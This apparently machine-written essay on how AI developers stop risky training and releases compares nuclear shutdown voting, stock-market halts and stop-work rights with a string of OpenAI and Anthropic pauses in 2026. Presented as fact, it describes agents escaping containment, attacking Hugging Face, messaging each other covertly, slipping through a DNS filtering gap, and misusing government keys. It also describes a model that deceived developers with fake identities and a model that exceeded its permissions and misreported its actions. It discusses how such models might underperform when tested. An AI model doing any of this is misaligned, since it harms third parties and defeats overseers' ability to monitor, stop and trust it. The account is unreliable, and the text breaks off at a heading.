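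If a number triggers a stop automatically, companies also have a reason to game it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. An AI developer could similarly produce a misleading test result, without meaning to deceive anyone, by training a model on tasks that resemble the test.

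Rules written in advance also don't cover dangers that nobody foresaw. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company paused access to a model built for very long tasks after staff trying it out saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. No preset threshold would have caught these failures, so a company that automates some of its stops still needs people who can order one for reasons the rules don't include.

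### Reactor shutdown and two-out-of-four voting

A reactor's protection system compares readings such as pressure, temperature, coolant flow and neutron levels with fixed limits. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. To shut the reactor down, the system cuts power to the magnets and the rods fall. A power failure has the same effect, so many faults in the protection system stop the reactor instead of leaving it unprotected. Operators can also shut the reactor down by hand. Under US standards, an automatic shutdown runs to completion once it has begun, and restarting takes a deliberate decision.

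One good reason to keep operators from interrupting an automatic safety system is that they can misread the situation. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the reactor shut down automatically within seconds of the first fault, and emergency pumps later started automatically to keep the core under water. The operators mistakenly thought the system held too much water and throttled the pumps, and about half the core melted.

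A single sensor is a poor basis for a shutdown that nobody can interrupt, so many plants measure each important quantity with four sensors and shut down when any two readings exceed the limit. Suppose each sensor gives a false alarm 1% of the time and misses a real emergency 5% of the time, and that the sensors fail independently.

A false shutdown then requires at least two false alarms at once. There are six pairs among four sensors, so the chance of exactly two false alarms is 6 × 0.01² × 0.99², or 0.059%. The chance of three or four is negligible. The system misses a real emergency only if at least three sensors fail. The chance of exactly three failures is 4 × 0.05³ × 0.95, and adding the chance of four gives 0.048%.

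| Rule for shutting down | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| The only sensor | 1% | 5% |
| Either of two sensors | 1.99% | 0.25% |
| Both of two sensors | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Two of three sensors | 0.03% | 0.73% |
| Two of four sensors | 0.06% | 0.05% |

With two sensors, a designer can reduce false alarms only by increasing misses, and vice versa. Voting among four sensors reduces false alarms by a factor of 17 and misses by a factor of about 100. Technicians can also take one of the four out for testing and still have a two-out-of-three vote.

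Backup parts make an automatic stop more reliable only if they fail independently. In February 1983, the protection system at the Salem plant in New Jersey correctly signaled a shutdown, but neither of the two circuit breakers that cut power to the rods opened, though either one would have been enough. Both breakers had the same type of part, which was poorly maintained and stuck. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later. The same failure had happened three days earlier, but nobody had noticed because an operator had pressed the manual button at almost the same moment as the automatic signal.

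Even a small shared weakness removes most of the benefit of voting. Suppose a tenth of each sensor's misses (0.5 percentage points of the 5%) come from a cause that makes all four sensors miss at once. Voting cannot correct those misses, so the overall miss rate is about 0.54%, eleven times the rate for independent sensors.

Tests of AI models probably share much more than a tenth of their errors. Four tests of a model's hacking ability may contain similar tasks, prompt the model in the same way and use the same AI system for grading. If the model saw such tasks in training, all four scores will be too high. If it detects that it is being tested and underperforms, all four tests may fail to reveal the danger. Adding a fifth test of the same kind would do little to correct these errors.

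A developer can get closer to independent errors by combining different kinds of evidence, such as an outside team's tests, monitoring of real use, and reports from staff. But nobody knows how correlated the errors of these methods are, so the voting arithmetic gives only a best case.

### Market halts and the magnet effect

Stock exchanges are a useful comparison because traders and AI companies, unlike nuclear fuel, change their behaviour when a shutdown rule exists.

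US exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if it falls 13%. Neither fall stops trading from 3:25 p.m. onward. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the rest of the day.

The 7% threshold stopped trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The index did not go on to fall 13% on any of those days, although it closed 12% down on the 16th.

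China's experience was much worse. Its rule took effect on 1 January 2016 and used an index of 300 large companies. A move of 5% in either direction stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% ended it for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5% shortly after 1 p.m. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% in about six minutes. On 7 January, the index hit both thresholds after less than 15 minutes of trading. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

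Many observers blamed a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so bring it about. If the index is down 4.5% and trading halts at 5%, a trader who may have to sell today does better to sell now than to risk being unable to. If enough traders reason this way, they push the fall to 5%. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam developed a mathematical version of this argument in 1994. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Hui Chen and colleagues modelled a market with a halt rule and found that the rule made prices more volatile and more likely to reach the threshold.

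The effect is hard to measure, because an index close to a threshold will often cross it anyway. If an index is down 6% and moves up or down at random, it will reach 7% before it recovers to 4% two times out of three, with no rush to sell. Researchers therefore have to show that prices accelerate more than chance would explain, and their results differ:

- David Cho and colleagues (2003) studied daily price limits on individual shares in Taiwan. Prices accelerated clearly towards the upper limit, but the evidence for the lower one was weak.
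- David Abad and Roberto Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where a share that reaches its limit goes into a short auction instead of being frozen.
- Kin Ming Wong and colleagues (2020) reported a magnet effect in the Chinese halts of 2016.
- A working group of US exchanges and trading firms found no significant magnet effect in March 2020, and concluded that the halts had calmed the market. Its members had designed and run the system, so they were not neutral judges.

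The halts were probably not the only reason for China's bad week. Investors expected a ban on sales by large shareholders to expire on 8 January, and the index fell by about 5% again on 11 January, after the halt rule had ended. But the halts made things worse because China's two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the United States. If an index moves at random after the first halt, the chance that it reaches the second threshold before recovering two points is one in two under the Chinese rule and one in four under the American one. The second Chinese threshold also closed the market for the day, so traders had a strong reason to sell as soon as the first halt ended.

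An AI company that expects its next test to trigger a stop has a similar reason to hurry, and could bring forward a release or finish a training run before the test. The Spanish result suggests that people have less reason to rush when crossing a threshold has mild, brief consequences. An automatic trigger for AI might therefore start with a short pause, with a large gap before anything more drastic.

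### What happens if nobody acts

Several arrangements fall between a fully automatic stop and one that depends on someone's judgement. They differ mainly in what happens when nobody does anything.

One is to stop first and review afterwards. The monitor that OpenAI built for its long-running model can pause a session and ask the user to examine what the model has been doing. This makes sense when a stop is cheap to reverse. Let p be the chance that an alarm is genuine, D the harm that the system would do during the review if it is, and F the cost of stopping needlessly. Stopping first is better when

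p × D > (1 − p) × F.

Suppose one alarm in 20 is genuine and a needless half-hour stop costs $25,000, including the restart. Stopping before anyone reviews the alarm is then worthwhile if a real emergency would do more than $475,000 of damage in that half-hour. A slower review gives an emergency more time to do damage, so an organisation whose reviewers are hard to reach has more reason to stop automatically.

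Another option is to stop unless the people who want to continue can justify it. The safety documentation that OpenAI proposed requiring for frontier training would work this way. The danger is that writing the justification becomes a routine that always ends in approval.

A third arrangement is a mandatory review with no default, like the one OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group carries out when a test score suggests a dangerous capability. If the reviewers disagree or take too long, things stay as they are. Before release, this favours caution because the model stays unreleased, but once a model is being trained or used, it allows the training or use to continue.

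A mandatory review also needs a way to stop people from skipping it. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without first getting approval from the safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied this to the *New York Times* in 2024, then confirmed it.

### OpenAI's half-hour rule and its central stop system

In August 2026 OpenAI announced a procedure under which staff are supposed to stop an activity when in doubt. It covers all use of Astra with tools, as well as training and evaluations that involve tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring picking up worrying activity. If the activity looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams get an urgent call. If they can't rule out a false alarm within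 30 minutes, they are "expected to pause" the activity.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that in such a case the process "is immediately halted". That makes the rule seem more automatic than it was, since a person still had to do the halting. Fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases was the eventual goal, but in early September the process still ran through people, according to The Next Web (2026).

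By 20 September, OpenAI had an automatic shutdown for at least some training. That day, an agent in training found a way to contact a chatbot on the internet. The monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

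Under the August rule, the teams should have paused the run within 45 minutes of the agent's action, but it continued for about two hours past that limit. Whatever delayed the responders, a weakness of the rule was that it relied on a person to carry out the stop. Stopping was meant to be the default, but the run would continue if nobody acted. A working timer that ended the run unless someone recorded a reason to continue would have avoided this weakness.

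OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop any of its research models. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also ends if the system breaks down. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the stop works whether or not a researcher has built an off switch into a particular program. Work also stops automatically, without waiting for a decision, if the monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet.

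When people still have to judge an alarm, the nominal maximum delay is just over an hour, with 30 minutes for the alert, 30 minutes for the review and 35 seconds for the stop. Nearly all of that is time for noticing and deciding, so a faster off switch would hardly shorten it. The actual delay can be longer, because the 30 minutes for the alert is a target and starts only when the monitoring picks something up. OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another messages for months before the attack on Hugging Face.

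An hour is too long to wait to stop any harm that software can complete by itself. An agent that takes one action every five seconds takes 720 in an hour, and a thousand such agents take 720,000. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in July thousands of OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and hundreds took part in the attack. In an hour, a one-gigabit-per-second connection can copy 450 gigabytes of stolen data, or possibly a large model's weights, compared with about 4 gigabytes in 35 seconds.

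Some harms happen too fast for even a 35-second stop to prevent. A single message can leak a password or instructions for a weapon, so the developer has to block it before it is sent. When the harm requires laboratory work or weeks of further training, an hour's delay matters little, and a careful review is usually worth the wait.

### The right to stop work

An employee may notice a danger that the monitoring and reviews have missed. In many hazardous industries, workers have stop-work authority, the right to halt a job they believe is dangerous. Since 2013, US rules for offshore oil and gas have required operators to give this right to everyone on a platform, "without fear of reprisal", when there is imminent danger. Work resumes only when the person with ultimate authority on the platform decides that the danger has passed. Making work easier to stop than to restart is sensible where a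 needless stop does far less harm than an accident.

People who have the authority to stop work do not always use it. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had that authority in April 2010, yet nobody stopped the job after pressure tests gave abnormal results, and the blowout killed 11 people. In a survey commissioned shortly before by the rig's owner, Transocean, nearly half of the workers questioned thought that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. In another survey in 2010, by the safety consultancy RAD Group, more than 2,600 workers reported intervening about two times in five when they saw something unsafe. The true figure may be lower, since people tend to overstate how well they behave.

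Toyota's workers stop work far more readily. A worker who sees a problem on the assembly line pulls a cord, which turns on a light and brings the team leader. The line keeps moving until the car reaches a fixed point, then halts automatically unless the leader has solved the problem. In a 1992 Harvard Business School case study of Toyota's Kentucky plant, Kazuhiro Mishina reported that each worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift, and that about one of those pulls stopped the line.

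Toyota's rule resembles OpenAI's half-hour rule, except that the line stops without anyone ordering it and the first pull of the cord only calls for help. A worker can therefore pull it without being certain and without seeming to accuse anyone. An AI company could copy this by letting any researcher start a short review of a training run and pausing the run automatically if the review doesn't settle the matter in time.

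Something like this might have helped OpenAI in spring 2026. In late May, one of its teams saw agents communicating through a message board and decided not to interfere, halt the work or tell anyone more senior, according to *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the company's technical report. So at least one team had noticed a warning sign about two months before the attack came to light. Yet when OpenAI's staff described the attack at a security conference in early August, they said employees had not known about the board, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. It isn't clear whether the team that saw the messages felt unable to stop the work or just didn't think they mattered. A more senior colleague might have judged the messages differently, but someone would have had to raise them first.

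Protections for AI staff mostly cover raising concerns. A California law in force since January 2026 bars large AI developers from retaliating against certain safety employees who report catastrophic risks. 日本時事新聞 reports that any OpenAI employee can propose that the company make an incident public, and that the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. Neither the law nor OpenAI's process gives a researcher the right to halt a training run.

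### Who can stop a model inside an AI company

At OpenAI, four groups have some power over a stop.

| Who | What they can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, security and research teams on call | Pause an activity after an urgent alert | The procedure covers only the activity that set off the alert |
| Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders | Review test results and recommend safeguards | The company's top leaders can reject its advice |
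| The company's top leaders | Make the final decision on those recommendations | A board committee oversees them |
| The board's Safety and Security Committee | Demand safeguards and halt a release | It depends on the company for information |

The groups that can act fastest are also the least independent. A researcher on call can pause a run within minutes, but works for the people who want it finished. The board committee faces less of that pressure, but can't meet within half an hour. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI leaves most of the important decisions to the two groups in between, both made up of company leaders.

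The board committee has used its power. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has opposed OpenAI's restructuring, committee chair Zico Kolter testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay to a model twice and had asked for more information on many other occasions. Outsiders can't tell, though, how often the committee should have used this power. A power to halt releases also would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had no plans to release the model that did most of the damage.

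Other companies divide the authority differently. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 left the final decision to its chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" together, which in effect gave the officer a veto and thus more power than OpenAI's advisory group has. But the officer, Jared Kaplan, was also a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, so he had a stake in the research. Google DeepMind's framework refers to "the appropriate corporate governance body" without making clear who sits on it. Microsoft leaves the decision to executive officers or people they appoint.

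Even a board with full legal authority may not be able to use it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. A board that ordered a long and expensive halt could face the same threat, although the OpenAI dispute was not about halting a model. A committee is in a stronger position if a rule that everyone accepted beforehand has already triggered the stop, because it then only has to refuse permission to restart.

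## Stopping a model before release: OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

From July to November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly stopped or postponed work on their most advanced models. In each case, the company that ordered the stop also decided when to end it. The table shows the main cases.

| What stopped | Trigger | How long | Restart condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: work on Astra without stricter security | Critical cyber capability not ruled out | From 7 August, ending separately for each kind of work | The work meets the new security standard |
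| OpenAI: some reinforcement learning | The Hugging Face incident and the Astra finding | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Safer research environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | No end date given | Tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet | 20 September to 1 October | Confidence in "additional safeguards" |
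| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse results than its predecessor on two safety tests | Permanent | None for this version |
| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Filters against misuse below its standard | Announced on 30 November, no end date | Better filters |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | No incident or test result named | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | Satisfactory progress on safety and security |

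The companies also restricted their own employees' use of some models. OpenAI paused access to its model for very long tasks until it had built better monitoring, and Anthropic delayed full internal use of a new model while testing it.

### OpenAI's pauses in August

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI explained on 18 August that, after the deployment halt on its research machines, it soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then reviewed the remaining work item by item to decide what could safely resume. The investigations were voluntary and limited. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, says they produced specific lessons but left important questions unanswered. Outsiders therefore can't be sure that the repairs dealt with every cause.

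Test results prompted the next stop. In early August, OpenAI's internal evaluations of Astra showed large advances in hacking and programming tasks. Based on these results and expert opinion, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical tier for cybersecurity, and announced this on 7 August. It had rated its earlier models no higher than High. Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI now had two separate reasons to worry about its research environment.

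The company paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of the model's weights. Work that met them continued. On 18 August OpenAI announced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, without giving its dates, and said that its largest planned run and a "significant number" of Astra experiments and training jobs were still on hold.

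OpenAI first moved safety work into the new environments, along with alignment work, which is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends and respond to human oversight. This was sensible, because a stop lasts longer than it has to if it also blocks the people fixing the fault.

Some restart conditions were easier to check than others. A security engineer can check whether an experiment runs in an isolated environment. For the largest run, OpenAI wanted to validate its safeguards and gather "more evidence of alignment", but did not say how much evidence would be enough.

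It is also unclear which problem the two-week pause was meant to solve. OpenAI's announcement cited the Hugging Face incident, the Astra finding and rapid progress in its research. Yet Forlini reported that the company told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety and alignment. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) interpreted this as a signal that Astra was showing signs of misalignment, but Altman did not say so, and the announcement reported no such test result. A developer that gives several reasons for a stop should say what would resolve each of them, because otherwise it can restart after fixing only the easiest.

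The Preparedness Framework's instruction to halt development at Critical required at least part of this. Read strictly, it would have stopped all development of Astra until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI announced its stricter controls together with the finding, so it could argue that it had specified them almost at once and needed to stop only the work that didn't meet them. The two-week pause also covered the latest models OpenAI meant to release, which no published threshold required. OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach extending beyond the current framework.

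The company said only that the cost was "great" and that its research was delayed. Its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used for the inference it covers (running a model, as opposed to updating its weights). If that inference made up half the computing in a training run, monitoring would add about 10% to the total.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told reporters on 18 August that the company also had to prepare for the same kind of development elsewhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

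### What had changed when OpenAI released Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, less than a month after reporting that the model might have reached the Critical tier. On 1 September, while the pause was still in force, the company confirmed that the model met the threshold, so the case for release depended on the safeguards.

Several of those were new. OpenAI now monitored all internal use of Astra with tools, whereas before August it had monitored only the work it considered riskiest. It had isolated much of its research from the internet and reserved the model's most powerful cyber functions for a small group of trusted testers. Astra also refused far more prohibited requests than GPT-5.6 Sol had, but a comparison of two different models can't show how much Astra improved between 7 August and its release.

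It is much harder to establish whether the model itself behaved better, because OpenAI published no comparison of Astra's conduct before and after the pause. Later in September, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, the released model created fake identities to deceive software developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and sent malicious code to open-source projects, as Jackson recounted. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the results harder to interpret. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, still found them concerning, partly because the model also attacked targets it had described as real.

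The August stops therefore probably made Astra harder to misuse and OpenAI's research environment harder to escape from. There is little public evidence that they made the model less inclined to do harm. That inclination matters at least as much as OpenAI's network security to a customer who gives an agent access to company accounts.

Even the improvement in containment was incomplete. In August OpenAI described network controls designed so that a single compromise would not give unauthorised access to the internet. TechSpot reported that on 20 September a model in training got out of containment through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into the numerical addresses computers use. OpenAI was still moving work into the new environments in August, and it isn't clear whether this training run had the full set of controls.

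### OpenAI's September training pause

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on the day of the escape and resumed on 1 October, 11 days later. Kanchwala described a narrower pause, covering training on tasks that involve external tools.

The public first heard about the pause on 25 September, five days after it began. A few hours earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. The timing made the pause seem like a response to these incidents rather than to its actual cause. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes two of them. At the Department of Education, agents found developer keys that gave access to data, though the data they gathered was already public. Other agents took freely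 available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, and posted it elsewhere online without being told to.

OpenAI's incident report linked the pause to the escape, as TechSpot noted. Which incident led to the pause affects what counts as a repair and what evidence to look for when judging the restart. Agents that have legitimate internet access and exceed their instructions need better training or narrower permissions. If a model escapes a closed environment, the environment needs stronger barriers and a working off switch.

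Customers kept their existing models, and Gangwar reported that OpenAI released two new ones, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in the week of 21 September, while its most advanced training was on hold. The release was consistent with the pause, because weak containment during training is little evidence about the safety of a different, finished model. But the phrase "OpenAI halts development" was misleading about how much had stopped.

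OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed. The condition for resuming was too vague for an outsider to check. The obvious fix was to remove internet access altogether. On 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed, OpenAI announced that it would do this for frontier training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). It may have cut the connections before the announcement, but it did not show that it had done so by 1 October.

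OpenAI said that by mid-November its strongest models were continually testing its containment for weaknesses, alongside the central stop system. This lets the company look for ways out without waiting for a model to try one during ordinary training. A model that is good at finding gaps is the best available tester, but it is also the system OpenAI is trying to contain, so the company needs another way to check that the model reports everything it finds.

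Two weeks after the restart, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten practices for incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that breach its operator's controls. One practice is to verify and strengthen containment before letting the agents resume. The guidance is voluntary, but it would have made the condition somewhat clearer, because verifying containment requires a test with a pass or fail result, and a company can be confident without having tested anything.

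### OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases

On 28 September, while its training was still paused, OpenAI published its proposal to require safety documentation "before continuing" frontier training runs. OpenAI called full safety cases its "north star" and set out initial guidelines for technical safeguards, operational practices, and investigations of incidents in which a model had been misaligned.

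Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as concerning whether a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. A safety case consists of an overall claim, smaller claims that together would establish it, and evidence for each. A reviewer can then challenge one claim at a time.

The escape on 20 September shows how this could work for a training run. Suppose the overall claim is that a run can continue for another month without a model doing serious harm outside the company. The claims and evidence below are illustrative and don't come from OpenAI's guidelines.

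| Claim | Possible evidence | What happened on 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot reach the internet | Repeated attempts by people and other models to get out | The model found a gap in the filtering |
| If it does, monitoring raises an alert quickly | Drills with staged breaches, timed from start to alert | The alert came within 15 minutes |
| After an alert, the run stops quickly | Regular trials of the off switch on live runs | The automatic shutdown failed |

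Setting out the argument this way helps a reviewer decide where more evidence would be most useful. Suppose the chance of an escape is 10%, monitoring catches 80% of escapes, and the off switch works 80% of the time. Both work in 64% of escapes, so the chance of an unchecked escape is 10% × 36%, or 3.6%. If the switch never works, the chance is 10%, however good the monitoring is. If the switch always works, the chance is 2%, and only better monitoring or containment can reduce it further.

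Numerical estimates are the weak point of a safety case for AI. An aircraft manufacturer can estimate how often a part fails from thousands of hours of use, while an AI developer may have only a handful of escapes to learn from. OpenAI acknowledged that safety cases for AI would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

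The argument that Feakins and colleagues describe concerns a system that somebody wants to deploy. A model in training is harder to assess because it keeps changing, so evidence from the first week may no longer apply in the fourth. A reviewer should therefore approve a training run only up to a certain point, such as a fixed amount of further computing or a score on a capability test, and require fresh evidence after that. OpenAI's phrase "before continuing" allows for repeated approval but doesn't specify how often it would happen.

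OpenAI acted on part of the proposal within two months. In November the company said it had introduced safety cases and now required one review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release. The reviewers still work for OpenAI, which also wrote the safety cases. In principle, an outsider could find the flaws in a safety case just as well if OpenAI published it.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

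On the day OpenAI published its guidelines, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was meant to handle complex tasks with less supervision. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against the model's unauthorised behaviour.

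The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety tests, which concerned acting beyond its permission and misreporting its actions. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model went further than users had asked without checking back for directions. Kanchwala adds that it reportedly tried to use external tools in unsafe ways. Each fault makes the other worse, because a user who receives a false report may not know that there is an action to undo.

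No threshold OpenAI has published seems to have required this decision. The capability tiers in the Preparedness Framework cover what a model can do in biology, cybersecurity and AI research, but GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it behaved. OpenAI did not name the two tests, publish the model's scores or disclose the scores needed to pass, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would also have stopped a model that did slightly better.

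The freeze applied only to this version. OpenAI said it would build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while working on the faults, Jackson reported. Reusing the base model lets the company keep the result of the expensive early training, so it loses mainly the later work and the revenue from an October launch. However, any fault that comes from the base model could return in a later version.

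How much harm the freeze prevented depends on what customers used instead. Suppose GPT-6.1 Astra would have exceeded its permission in 3% of tasks and GPT-6 Astra does so in 2%. Over a million tasks done with GPT-6 Astra instead, the freeze would have averted 10,000 of 30,000 incidents, or a third. It would have increased incidents among any customers who switched to a rival model with a rate above 3%.

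Most of the experts who commented welcomed the decision. Baronchelli found it peculiar that anyone would debate it, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a vehicle whose brakes sometimes fail. But he also pointed out that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely this model was to cause harm. He warned that testing agents one at a time can't always predict how they will behave together, because the size of a group can change the outcome. If so, a model could meet OpenAI's standard in individual tests and still fail when hundreds of copies work on the same task.

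The doubts were mainly about who had made the decision. Barez called it great news that a company was willing to stop a release after poor safety results, but wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how companies make such decisions. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called it "one small step" and argued that governments should set enforceable limits. He thought slowing down was not the point and that the more AI companies talked about it, the less changed. Jackson thought OpenAI had made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. He distrusted the company, citing its repeated failures to secure its models and the weeks it apparently took to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

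These objections and the praise can both be right. One good decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes give up a launch for safety, in this case the day before its annual developer conference. Outsiders still can't tell how many other models with similar faults the company has released, because they heard about this one only after OpenAI had decided to stop it.

### Whether the freeze improved the next version

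By November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra may well have helped by giving OpenAI time to fix it, but good safety test results for the successor can't establish that without a baseline. Outsiders can't run the same tests on both versions because OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. The choice of test also matters, because a model could report its actions more honestly than its predecessor and still exceed its authority just as often.

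Even a large improvement between the two versions could have causes other than the freeze. In August, well before the freeze, OpenAI announced that it was applying alignment methods to more of its training, teaching models to be more honest about their actions, and improving the reward models that score their behaviour. Those changes might have produced a better GPT-6.2 Astra even if its predecessor had gone on sale in October. In that case, the freeze would have protected customers from a worse model for several weeks without affecting the next one.

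Selection also complicates the comparison. OpenAI had just shown that it would hold back a model that did badly on its safety tests, so the versions it releases will tend to be those that do well. This helps if the tests reflect how models behave in ordinary use, but good results are falsely reassuring if developers have learned to pass the tests.

OpenAI could settle much of this by running GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same new tests and publishing all three results. To separate the effect of the freeze from better training methods, it would also have to say which fixes it started because of the cancellation. Without that information, a good result for GPT-6.2 Astra would be encouraging about the released model but only weak evidence that stopping the earlier one was worthwhile.

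### Anthropic's measures in November

Anthropic's stops followed its finding that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for progress accelerated by AI. The threshold is met if the company either observes such a speed-up or expects one. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". It did not claim to have seen a sufficient effect from current ones. Five days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, probably in large part because of help from AI.

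A threshold based on expectations triggers earlier than one based on observation. This matters particularly for AI research, because by the time a speed-up is observed, the models are already helping to build their successors. But a forecast is easier to dispute than a measurement, so a company could avoid the threshold by lowering its forecast, though Anthropic did the opposite.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, while customers kept the current models. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company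 wanted the time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. The delay covers only that run, and the rest of Anthropic's research and development can continue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026).

Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests and answers, did not yet meet the standard it believed more capable models needed. In the passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei ties the pause to better classifiers and gives no date. The six-week delay in the headline, which could be mistaken for a delay to this release, applies to the start of pretraining on a later model.

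The release freeze is clearly a risk-triggered halt, because the launches could have gone ahead with classifiers that met Anthropic's standard. The pretraining delay is a borderline case. Amodei said that no particular incident or concern had led to it and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The threshold statement came only 20 days earlier, so the two may be connected, but the timing doesn't prove it.

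More than 100 technical employees moved from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to projects that included alignment. The transfer could matter more than the delay. If they had instead spent six weeks preparing a larger training run, Anthropic would have begun in January with that run better prepared and few new safeguards. Moving them slows the work that makes models more capable and speeds up the repairs, though the effect depends on how long they stay and how useful their skills are there.

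Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model to improve future ones. Without the wait, a new model could start speeding up the development of its successor before anyone had learned much about it, and any hidden fault could affect the successor too. During the wait, staff can study the new model in other uses and still use the previous one to help with research.

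Fourteen days may be enough to notice an obvious fault, such as a model that often ignores its instructions. It would be too short for a subtle one, since OpenAI's agents exchanged messages for months before their attack on Hugging Face. The period also ends after fourteen days whether or not the staff have learned anything. A stronger version would require a minimum amount of testing and extend the wait if the results were unclear.

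Ortutay reported that Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because the top US developers are usually within a few months of one another and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. It may postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by much less. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, put that effect at a median of two to three days in December.

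### Whether a rule required Anthropic to act

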